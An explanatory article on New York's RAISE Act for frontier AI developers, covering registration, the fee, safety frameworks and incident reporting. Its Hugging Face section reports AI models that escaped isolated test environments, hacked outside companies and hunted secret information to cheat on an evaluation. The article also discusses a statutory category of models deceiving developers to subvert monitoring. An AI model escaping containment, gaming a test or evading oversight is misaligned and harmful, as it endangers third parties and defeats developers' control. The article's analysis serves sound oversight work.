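# New York's September 2026 AI announcement: developer registration under the RAISE Act and a possible AI kill switch

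## The announcement of September 21, 2026 and its background

On September 21, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul held a press conference in Manhattan about the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, a state law on the most powerful artificial intelligence models. The law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires the largest companies that build such models to register with the state, publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Hochul announced that registration would begin in November and introduced the first full-time employee of the office that will implement the law. She also said that the state might look into an AI "kill switch", a way to slow, suspend or shut down a model in an emergency.

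Four people joined Hochul, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. They were Marc Gilman, the technology lawyer hired by the office; Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the Democrats who sponsored the RAISE Act; and Attorney General Letitia James. James's office can sue developers that break the law, and she warned companies at the event that violations could bring civil penalties, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

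Most of what Hochul described that day was already law. The final text, which she had signed in March, contains all the main duties: a published safety framework, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, regular summaries of risk assessments, and registration. The bill that carries this text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also sets the date of January 1, 2027. Hochul had already announced the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, in her State of the State address earlier in the year. A summer release from her office, reposted as EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, had identified the RAISE Act as DIGIT's first task.

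The hire and the November start were both new decisions, though news outlets disagreed about what would happen in November. Spangler wrote that the state would start requiring developers to register that month, and Infobae called the November registration mandatory. World Journal's *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」*, a Chinese-language report, said that from November the state would guide developers through registration to prepare for January 1. That description fits the statute better, because the clause that forbids a large developer to operate in New York without a filing has no force until the law takes effect. After the state opened its registration portal, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* also gave January 1, 2027 as the date by which companies must register. November was therefore when registration opened, and a company could legally wait until the last days of December to register.

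The kill switch was much less settled than either decision. Spangler reported that Hochul said the state could investigate one, and World Journal reported that the state would study whether AI systems need one. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, described it as a possibility under exploration and left open whether AI companies or the government would control it. The RAISE Act does not provide for a kill switch. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported only that Hochul would spend the coming months exploring ways to build on the act.

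### Which developers the law covers

The RAISE Act applies to very few companies because its definitions narrow its scope in stages. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (single steps of arithmetic on whole numbers or decimals). The count includes the original training run and everything the developer does to the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower body of material) and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

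The threshold is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the scale of a modern data-center AI processor, would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach it. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about 116 days. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so they need more chips or more time. The organizations that reach the threshold will therefore tend to be those that can run tens of thousands of chips for months.

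A count of operations measures how much computing goes into training a model, and only indirectly how dangerous the model is. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, giving it part of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The definition does not mention the computing behind those outputs, so a capable small model could fall below the threshold. The count is still practical because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody knows for certain what the model will be able to do.

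A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, so a company becomes one at the start of a training run, before it has a product. The company must also have used, or intend to use, that much computing itself. This condition excludes the thousands of businesses that rely on other developers' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that firms are not frontier developers if they only use, license, host or build applications on another developer's model, including through a paid connection to that developer's servers. For example, a hospital that runs its booking system on a commercial chatbot has no obligations under this law.

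The heaviest duties, registration among them, fall only on a large frontier developer. That is a frontier developer which, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Several things follow from the wording:

- Revenue from any business counts, and affiliates include parent companies, subsidiaries and companies under the same control. A small AI laboratory inside a big corporation is therefore large for the purposes of the act.
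- Money from investors is not revenue. A start-up that had raised billions and sold almost nothing could train a frontier model and still escape registration. It would remain a frontier developer, with a duty to publish basic facts about each new model and to report critical safety incidents.
- The test looks back a year, so revenue in 2026 decides who is large on the day the law takes effect.

The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register. Other companies very likely must register too. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each take in far more than $500 million a year, so whether the law covers them depends only on the computing threshold, which Google's Gemini models have almost certainly passed. The state had no official list in September because DIGIT will compile one from the filings it receives.

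The act applies wherever a company has its headquarters. It covers frontier models that developers build, release or run "in whole or in part" in New York, which includes any widely available chatbot, and its definitions contain no exception for foreign companies. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research on AI, as well as Empire AI, a research initiative that Hochul launched to develop AI for public benefit. It also excludes government bodies, because its definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental entities.

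### From passage to the final text

Hochul signed the RAISE Act in two stages, fourteen weeks apart, and summaries written between the two signatures can mislead, because the second replaced nearly everything in the first. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025), a legislative tracker's entry for the original bill, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* give these dates:

| Date | Step |
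|---|---|
| March 27, 2025 | The original bill enters the Senate as S6953 |
| June 12, 2025 | The legislature passes it |
| December 19, 2025 | Hochul signs it, with an agreement to rewrite it |
| January 2026 | Gounardes introduces the rewrite, S8828 |
| March 11, 2026 | The rewrite passes the second chamber |
| March 27, 2026 | Hochul signs the rewrite |
| January 1, 2027 | The law takes effect |

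The rewrite is what New York calls a chapter amendment. After a bill passes, the governor can agree on changes with the legislature, sign the bill as it stands, and wait for a follow-up law to make the changes. Here the changes were sweeping. Hochul first proposed to replace the whole bill with the exact wording of a weaker California law, SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), and legislators then negotiated some stricter measures back in. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026.

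Hochul signed the first version a week after President Donald Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Because New York's law was close to California's, the two states would be setting much the same rules for the industry while Congress had set none.

The final law is milder than the bill of June 2025. It lacks the original ban on releasing certain unsafe models, and its fines are lower. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the $500 million revenue test replaced a test based on computing, which narrowed the group of developers with the fullest duties. New York's law is stricter than California's in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and California has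 no registration or fee. But California protects employees who report dangers at their companies, and the RAISE Act has no such provision.

The sponsors emphasized what they had kept. Their release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), presented the signing as a win over millions of dollars of lobbying by technology companies. That description was fair, since the law had survived, but it left out how much of the text had changed before the signing.

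The amendment also delayed the law's effective date to the start of 2027. The original bill would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. When Hochul made her announcement in Manhattan, the RAISE Act had been law for nine months but did not yet require developers to do anything.

Edwards called the press conference "a significant about-face" for a governor who had worked to weaken the same law a year before. The record partly supports that description. World Journal reported that when reporters asked Hochul whether she regretted the changes, she did not answer directly but said the law could be stronger and the legislature could act in its next session. Her tone had shifted since she asked for California's wording, but she did not commit to any particular provision.

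Her two guests from the legislature were more specific. Gounardes had already introduced two more bills. One would require large frontier developers to undergo an independent review every year, and the other would have the state set minimum standards for their safety frameworks. Both were still in committee in the Senate. Bores wanted the state to get more data from the companies and to consider broader requirements for monitoring and testing models.

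### The setting in September 2026

Earlier that month, executives of several major AI companies had called for an industrywide slowdown in development, Spangler reported. The request was unusual because these companies compete on speed, and it gave Hochul an argument for government action. In a September 9 statement, which the local radio station WLEA published as *Hochul Issues A Statement, With A Warning About A.I* (2026), she said that government had a responsibility to act when the people building the most powerful systems were "sounding the alarm" about potentially catastrophic risks. She used the phrase again on September 21 to criticize Trump for failing to respond.

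The RAISE Act is mainly a disclosure law and does not give the executives what they asked for. A developer that registers, publishes its framework, follows it and reports its incidents may train new models as fast as it likes. The state also cannot use the act to hold every company to the same pace, which an industrywide slowdown would require. This helps explain why Hochul was talking about additions to the law when it had already been signed and given a start date.

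Recent incidents had also made the subject more urgent. Spangler linked the announcement to several cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Anthropic had disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons.

New York had taken other steps to address the industry's risks before the press conference. In July, Hochul signed an executive order that halted construction of large data centers for a year. The week before the event, James's office publicized an online portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. The portal does not give those workers the legal protection that the RAISE Act lacks.

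The press conference also took place while heads of government were in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. WRFA reported that Hochul used the occasion to urge federal and world leaders to act on AI safety. In her September 9 statement, she had conceded that states could not solve the problem alone.

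## How developers register with New York

A developer registers by filing a disclosure statement with DIGIT under section 1428 of the state's General Business Law (full text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York, even in part, unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of administering the law.

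The ban covers more than selling a product. Under the New York State Senate's text of the act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Posting a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) for anyone to download would therefore count as deployment, but lending the model to outside specialists mainly for evaluation would not. The act does not define "develop" or "operate", but in ordinary English they cover a company that trains a model only for its own staff to use.

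Registration is much weaker than licensing. Section 1428 gives DIGIT no power to refuse a statement because a model seems dangerous, and a company that has filed and paid can carry on without waiting for approval.

### Who has to file

Whether a company must file depends on how much computing power it has used, its corporate group's revenue, its connection to New York and the act's exemptions. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act: 2027 Requirements and Compliance Guide* advises developers to record their answers on each point in a memo.

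Alder is an independent start-up in San Francisco. It used 8 × 10^25 operations for its model's original training run and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The act adds these together, and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold of 10^26, so Alder is a frontier developer. It sells its chatbot to people in Brooklyn, so it deploys the model in New York. Alder has no affiliates, and its 2026 revenue was $420 million, below the $500 million threshold. It therefore does not have to file a disclosure statement or pay toward the office, but it still has the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer.

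Suppose Alder's revenue rises to $650 million in 2027. It becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028, and needs a statement on file that day because section 1428 has no grace period. Alder would know this months ahead. A company with revenue very close to $500 million would have a harder time, because any duty to file would begin on January 1, probably weeks before its accountants had a final figure for the previous year.

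Birch, the second company, is a 60-person laboratory in Seattle with revenue of $5 million. It belongs to a publicly traded logistics group that took in $40 billion in 2026. Birch trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which the group uses to plan deliveries. Nobody outside the group has access to it. Because the group controls Birch, it is an affiliate, and its $40 billion counts toward Birch's revenue. Birch is therefore a large frontier developer. The group runs the model at a warehouse in Buffalo, so the model operates partly in New York and Birch must file by January 1, 2027.

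Small changes to the facts would alter that result. If the group held 30 percent of Birch and did not control it, the group's revenue would not count and Birch would fall far below the revenue threshold. The act does not define control by a percentage of ownership, so lawyers could argue either way about a joint venture with two equal owners. If the group used the model only in Washington State, with no development work in New York, the act would not apply to the model.

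It is unclear how slight a connection to New York is enough for the act to apply. The text sets no minimum number of users, employees or servers, so a single engineer working on the model from home in Albany might be enough. DIGIT could settle this by writing rules, which the act authorizes it to do.

The university exemption covers New York institutions only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models, according to the New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026). A large private university needs the exemption because it counts as a "person" under the act and can easily have revenue above $500 million. A New York university that sold commercial access to a frontier model would probably lose the exemption for that business, and a company founded by its professors would not be exempt. A Massachusetts university whose model is used in New York has no exemption either.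 The Empire AI consortium, by contrast, is exempt whether or not it is doing research.

### What the disclosure statement contains

Section 1428 requires four kinds of information:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office it has in New York State
- its owners above a set percentage
- the names and contact details of a first, second and third contact, who receive inquiries about the act from DIGIT and other government bodies

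These are minimum contents. DIGIT decides the form of the statement and may require any other information in it.

The ownership rules depend on whether the company is private or public. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of the company. Beneficial ownership generally means ownership in substance, so an investor who holds shares through a shell company should still be listed. The developer must also list anyone who owned that much at any time in the previous five years. This would include an investor whose stake fell from 6 percent to 4 percent during that period because the company issued new shares.

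If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50 percent. Few public companies have a majority owner, so many would have few or no owners to list. Federal securities rules already require most investors to disclose holdings above 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares, so the state loses less information than the difference between 5 and 50 percent suggests.

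A company like Birch fits both rules because it is closely held and has a publicly traded parent. Under either rule, its list of current owners would contain one name, the logistics group. Only the private-company rule would also require it to name past owners, such as founders who sold the laboratory to the group three years ago. The act does not specify which rule takes priority.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or the information in the statement changes materially. A company that files in December 2026 and has nothing to update would renew in December 2028. The act does not define a material change or specify how many days a developer has to report one. A new majority owner would almost certainly count as one, and the departure of the third contact might.

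Oddly, the sale of a model triggers renewal even though the form's minimum contents do not include the names of the developer's models. They also do not include how much computing the developer used or where it trains its models. DIGIT could add all of these to the form.

The state must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, without their contacts' details. Section 1428 withholds only the contact information, which suggests that DIGIT could also publish the addresses and owners in each statement, but it doesn't have to. Someone who wanted the rest of a statement could try requesting it under New York's Freedom of Information Law. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and summaries of risk assessments from that law, but not disclosure statements. The information law's own exceptions, such as those for trade secrets and personal privacy, could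 still apply.

### The November portal and the January deadline

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DFS directs large developers to complete registration by January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect. According to the National Law Review, a company registers by setting up access to the portal, confirming that the person filing has authority to act for it, and submitting the information for its disclosure statement.

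Some press accounts in September did not clearly distinguish the opening of registration from the deadline, although they included both dates. WRFA, for example, reported that developers would have to register "come November" and then said the duty to file would start on January 1. Only the January date is binding. Because January 1 is a public holiday, the last working day for filing is Thursday, December 31.

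Infobae and The Paypers reported the portal's opening but did not name any company that had already registered. DIGIT does not have to publish its list before January 1, so a company could have filed in November without the public knowing.

### The supervisory fee

Registered developers pay a supervisory fee, which the act calls an "assessment", a word it also uses for studies of a model's risks. DFS divides the cost of administering the act among the large frontier developers in "pro rata shares". That cost includes indirect expenses, which would normally mean things like part of the department's rent and computer systems. Smaller frontier developers such as Alder do not pay the fee.

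The act does not specify what the pro rata, or proportional, shares are based on. DFS could divide the cost equally, or by revenue, computing power or number of models. The National Law Review reminded developers in late November to plan for the payment but gave no formula.

The choice could matter a great deal to a smaller company. In the hypothetical example below, DFS has to recover $10.4 million in a year, the amount the state budgeted for carrying out the act according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. Four developers register, and their revenues are invented.

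| Developer | Annual revenue | Fee in equal shares | Fee in proportion to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $300 billion | $2.6 million | $7.8 million |
| Second | $90 billion | $2.6 million | $2.34 million |
| Third | $9 billion | $2.6 million | $234,000 |
| Fourth | $1 billion | $2.6 million | $26,000 |

The fourth developer would pay 100 times as much under equal shares as under a division by revenue. That fee would still be only about 0.25% of its revenue, which is unlikely to make any developer leave New York. The real figures will differ, because the budget may include one-time setup costs for the office and no one knows how many companies will register. With eight developers, an equal share would fall to $1.3 million.

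DFS already charges other industries for supervision, and its system for cryptocurrency firms shows how billing might work for AI developers. According to Dodd Frank Update, each firm with a "bitlicense", the state's license for cryptocurrency business, receives four quarterly estimated bills in a fiscal year and a fifth that corrects them to match what the department actually spent. If DFS used this method for AI developers, which the RAISE Act does not require, they would pay on estimates from the start and settle the difference later.

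A developer must file a statement and pay its share to operate in New York. It can hardly breach the payment requirement before DFS has calculated that share and sent a bill, so the statement is likely to matter more than the payment on January 1.

### The fine for a missing or false filing

DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a required statement or correct false information in one. DIGIT must first give notice and hold a hearing, but it does not need to sue. It can also charge an amount equal to any fees owed, so a company would not save the supervisory fee by staying off the register.

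For companies of this size, $1,000 a day is a tiny sum. It adds up to $365,000 a year. The smallest developer the rule can apply to, with revenue of just over $500 million a year, takes in about $1.4 million a day.

The law firm Davis Polk reads the $1,000 daily fine as also applying to late payment of the fee. The text of section 1428 supports a narrower reading, in which the fine covers only missing and false filings, and a developer that pays late faces only a charge equal to the amount it owes. The clause on fines also mistakenly refers to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. A developer might contest a fine on that basis, although the rest of the section makes the intended meaning fairly plain.

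The fine comes on top of any other penalty under the act. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, when a large developer fails to "transmit a compliant document", and a missing disclosure statement could well count as such a failure. The state has not explained which penalties it would seek. A spokesperson told reporters that it could act against companies that do not register but declined to give details, The Paypers reported.

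### What registration adds to published frameworks

A disclosure statement includes the developer's name and address, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic do not hide, and it does not have to say whether a model is dangerous. Large developers must explain their safety practices in a separate document, the frontier AI framework, and publish it on their websites. If the state already has the framework, the disclosure statement may seem to add very little.

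The main reply is that the form identifies who is answerable. A framework describes procedures, and the act does not require it to name the company's owners or a person officials can call. The other public document, the transparency report that accompanies a new model, must include a way to contact the developer, but a web contact form would be enough. If DIGIT learned outside business hours that a model may have helped with a cyberattack, a disclosure statement would give it three named people to try, while without one it might have to start with customer service.

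The contacts are responsible for "receiving inquiries", but section 1428 does not require them to answer within a set time or take personal responsibility for what the company does. The register may also miss a change of owner. On a literal reading of the definition, a company that buys a finished frontier model but has never trained one is not a frontier developer. The buyer might therefore have no duty to file, even though the seller would have to renew its statement.

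A more serious weakness is that developers decide for themselves whether they must register. Outsiders usually cannot see how much computing went into a model, and the act gives DIGIT no express power to inspect a company's training records. A developer that wrongly puts its total just below 10^26 operations would not appear on the register. Publishing the list partly remedies this, because employees and competitors can see who is missing. Competitors also have a financial reason to report a missing company, since each additional company on the register lowers their share of the fee.

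Registration is most useful for developers that the public has barely heard of. In November Hochul also opened a state research center at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* pointed out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. Registration does not give the center access to unreleased models, but it does publicly list companies like Birch, which has no outside customers and has never released a model. For the best-known laboratories, the criticism that registration is just paperwork is mostly fair, unless DIGIT uses its power over the form to ask for more, such as the name of each frontier model and the computing power behind it.

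## What developers must publish and report

Besides registering with the state, developers must disclose how they handle danger. Section 1421 of the General Business Law requires them to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. Section 1422 requires them to send DIGIT regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and to report serious incidents within days. Most of these duties depend on the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

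### What counts as a catastrophic risk

In the text from the New York State Senate (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

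- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

Many harms fall outside this definition. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 60 people over a year, the deaths would not count, because they would come from many separate conversations and bad advice is not on the list. A cyberattack in which a criminal gang directed each of the model's steps would probably not count either, because humans would be supervising the model.

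The act also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that anyone could find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under section 1423, a fall in the value of shares is also not property damage. If a cyberattack cost a bank $200 million to repair and reduced its market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count toward the threshold.

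### The frontier AI framework

Large frontier developers must put their published frameworks into practice. Each framework must describe in detail how the developer handles ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework
2. setting thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
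3. reducing the risks that those tests reveal
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a change to a model is big enough to require a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by outsiders or staff
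8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that the company follows these procedures
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The act sets no minimum standard for any of these. For example, a developer could comply whether it holds back any model that helps a beginner with a single step toward a biological weapon or only models that can guide a beginner through the whole process. A developer must also explain how it uses outside evaluators, but the act does not specify how many it needs or what they must be able to see.

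A developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek penalties if it does not. This gives companies a reason to promise little. For example, a commitment to test models for a certain danger "where appropriate" is harder to break than a commitment to test every model for it before release.

John Bailey defends this general approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute. He argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is persuasive for capability thresholds, since a test written into law in 2025 could easily be useless by 2027. It is weaker for a rule such as a minimum amount of outside testing, which would go out of date much more slowly.

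The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information. For companies that already had a framework, the main change is that the act requires them to follow it.

A developer can still rewrite its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and it has 30 days to publish any material change along with a justification. On a literal reading, a company could loosen a threshold on March 1, release a model under it on March 10 and explain the change on March 31. The report published with the new model might reveal the change sooner, but only if it summarized the risk assessment in enough detail.

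### The transparency report for each new model

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report lists the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

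None of these items concerns how dangerous the model is. Alder, the hypothetical start-up with $420 million in revenue, could therefore release a very capable model and publish a report with no safety results.

A large frontier developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The act accepts a "system card" or "model card", a document on a model's abilities and test results, if it contains the required information. Leading laboratories already release one with each major model, which makes the duty less of a burden.

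The developer has some control over when it owes a new report. The act does not define a substantial modification, and the developer's framework must explain how the company decides that a model has changed enough to count as one. Companies update popular chatbots often, so a developer that sets a high threshold could make many small changes without publishing anything new.

Section 1421 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large frontier developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A developer has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

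### Summaries of risk from internal use

A company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it. The public may learn nothing about such a model, because only deployment triggers a transparency report. The act partly fills this gap by requiring large frontier developers to send DIGIT a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models.

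The September announcement called these filings "quarterly assessments", according to WRFA. That phrase is slightly misleading because DIGIT receives only a summary of each assessment, the summary covers only internal use, and the schedule can vary. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can request another reasonable schedule in writing and use it if DIGIT agrees. Under current DFS guidance, according to the National Law Review, summaries are due within 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter. The deadline for the first full quarter under the law, January to March 2027, would be April 30.

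The word "any" may leave a loophole, since section 1422 does not expressly require an assessment each quarter. A company that had not made an assessment could say it had nothing to summarize. This excuse has limits, because the company must describe in its framework how it assesses internal risks and then do what it described.

These summaries matter most for developers like Birch, the hypothetical laboratory whose parent company uses its model to plan deliveries. If Birch never makes the model available to a third party, it never has to publish a transparency report. Its framework would be public, but the only information outside the company about what the model could do might be in DIGIT's confidential file.

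### Critical safety incidents

All frontier developers, including small ones like Alder, must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT. The act defines four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changes to or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
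- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

This definition can produce odd results. A developer would probably have to file a report if a warehouse robot directed by its frontier model stopped obeying its operators and broke a worker's wrist. But if thieves copied the weights of the most powerful model in the world, the definition would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody got hurt. By then the thieves might have been running the model for months without its safeguards, and the developer might never find out that its model was involved in the injury.

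DIGIT's incident reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The act does not expressly require the model's name, the number of people harmed, or what the developer has done to stop the problem. DIGIT could write rules to ask for more, including information about what happens after an incident.

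### The 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines

A developer must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. Because of the second condition, a developer cannot postpone its report by keeping an internal investigation open.

Suppose Birch's model also controls automated trucks in the Buffalo warehouse, and one of them injures a worker at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday. At first everyone blames a faulty brake. At 4 p.m. on Wednesday, an engineer finds records showing that the model overrode repeated commands to stop. Birch now has good reason to believe that it lost control of the model and that this caused the injury, so its report is due by 4 p.m. on Saturday. Even if its investigators need another three weeks to confirm the cause, Birch must still meet that deadline, though it can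 file an amended report later.

The example assumes that Birch "learns" a fact as soon as one engineer learns it. The act does not specify whose knowledge counts, and a company might argue that the reporting period should start when the engineer tells a manager or a lawyer. The National Law Review advises developers to record when facts became known, who assessed them and when the company decided whether to report.

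If a developer finds that a critical safety incident puts people in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt, it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. If other trucks in Buffalo were still ignoring commands on Wednesday afternoon, Birch would have until 4 p.m. on Thursday to alert someone who could protect the workers. A filing with DIGIT might not be enough, since DIGIT is part of a financial regulator. Birch would still be wise to file with DIGIT too, because the act does not clearly excuse it from the 72-hour report.

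The 24-hour rule has a serious gap because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that harm has already happened. A developer that learned, before any attack, that a terrorist group held stolen model weights might have no duty under this rule to warn anybody. Other laws could require a warning, and most companies would presumably give one anyway.

### Would the Hugging Face breach have been reportable?

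In July 2026, AI models from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model for internal use only, and had turned off some safeguards to measure what they could fully do. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got past the controls that separated them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI described these actions as an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

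The models were looking for secret information that would help them in the evaluation, Rachel Metz reported in Bloomberg's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had left their test environments and reached three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

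The RAISE Act was not yet in effect. If it had been, OpenAI would have had to compare the event with the four kinds of critical safety incident.

The clause on model weights would not apply. Even if the models had gained access to a frontier model's weights at OpenAI or Hugging Face, the clause requires that the access result in death or bodily injury, and published accounts of the breach do not describe any. The clause on loss of control would not apply either. OpenAI plainly lost control of its models for a time, in the ordinary sense, but this clause also requires death or bodily injury, and nobody appears to have been physically hurt.

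The clause on catastrophic harm comes closer to applying, because the models carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control, and both kinds of conduct are on the act's list. But the harm was far too small, with no reports of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The act's definition makes the size of the disaster part of the risk, so the argument that the risk "materialized" as soon as the models broke out, whatever the damage, is weak.

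OpenAI's models subverted its controls, but it is unclear whether they used "deceptive techniques" against the company, because the act does not define the phrase. Exploiting a gap in the controls is different from lying to the people who enforce them. Trying to cheat on a test is arguably deceptive, but it deceives the developer about the answers, while the act requires deception that subverts controls or monitoring.

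The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, though this is also open to argument. The test was meant to measure hacking inside a closed environment, and OpenAI itself said that it did not intend the escape. But OpenAI had told the models to pursue advanced attacks, so its lawyers could say that the test was designed to elicit this behavior. The breach would also have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which seems plausible for models that can break into a real company without human help.

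The required connection to New York is another obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol would easily meet this requirement because it was available to the public. The internal research model, which OpenAI says was responsible for much of the activity, might not meet it unless some of the work on the model took place in the state.

OpenAI could have reasonably argued that it had nothing to report. A cautious company would probably have reported anyway, because the filing is short and confidential, and wrongly not filing could bring a penalty.

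Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI published its first account on July 21. If the breach was reportable, and assuming for illustration that OpenAI had the necessary facts on July 16, its report to New York would have been due on July 19, two days before it published that account.

California's experience suggests that the gap is real. SB 53 was already in force in July but did not cover the breach, as *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. OpenAI later asked California to amend the law so that developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. According to Engadget, the trigger under the proposal would be a security breach,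 and no injury would be required.

Other critics think the reporting duty covers too few models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models small enough to run on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) that changes its strategy as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites this work and argues for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. New York's system would miss an attack by such a worm if the model behind it was below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Covering small models would be difficult, though, because anyone may be running a copy, and often no single company can notice and report an incident.

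### How California and Illinois differ

New York's framework, transparency report and definition of catastrophic risk closely match California's, according to Morrison Foerster. A company that has complied with California's SB 53 since January 2026 can therefore reuse most of its documents. Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in the country to require third-party safety auditors.

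| | New York, RAISE Act | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2027 | January 2026 | Start of 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, within 15 days | Yes |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yes |

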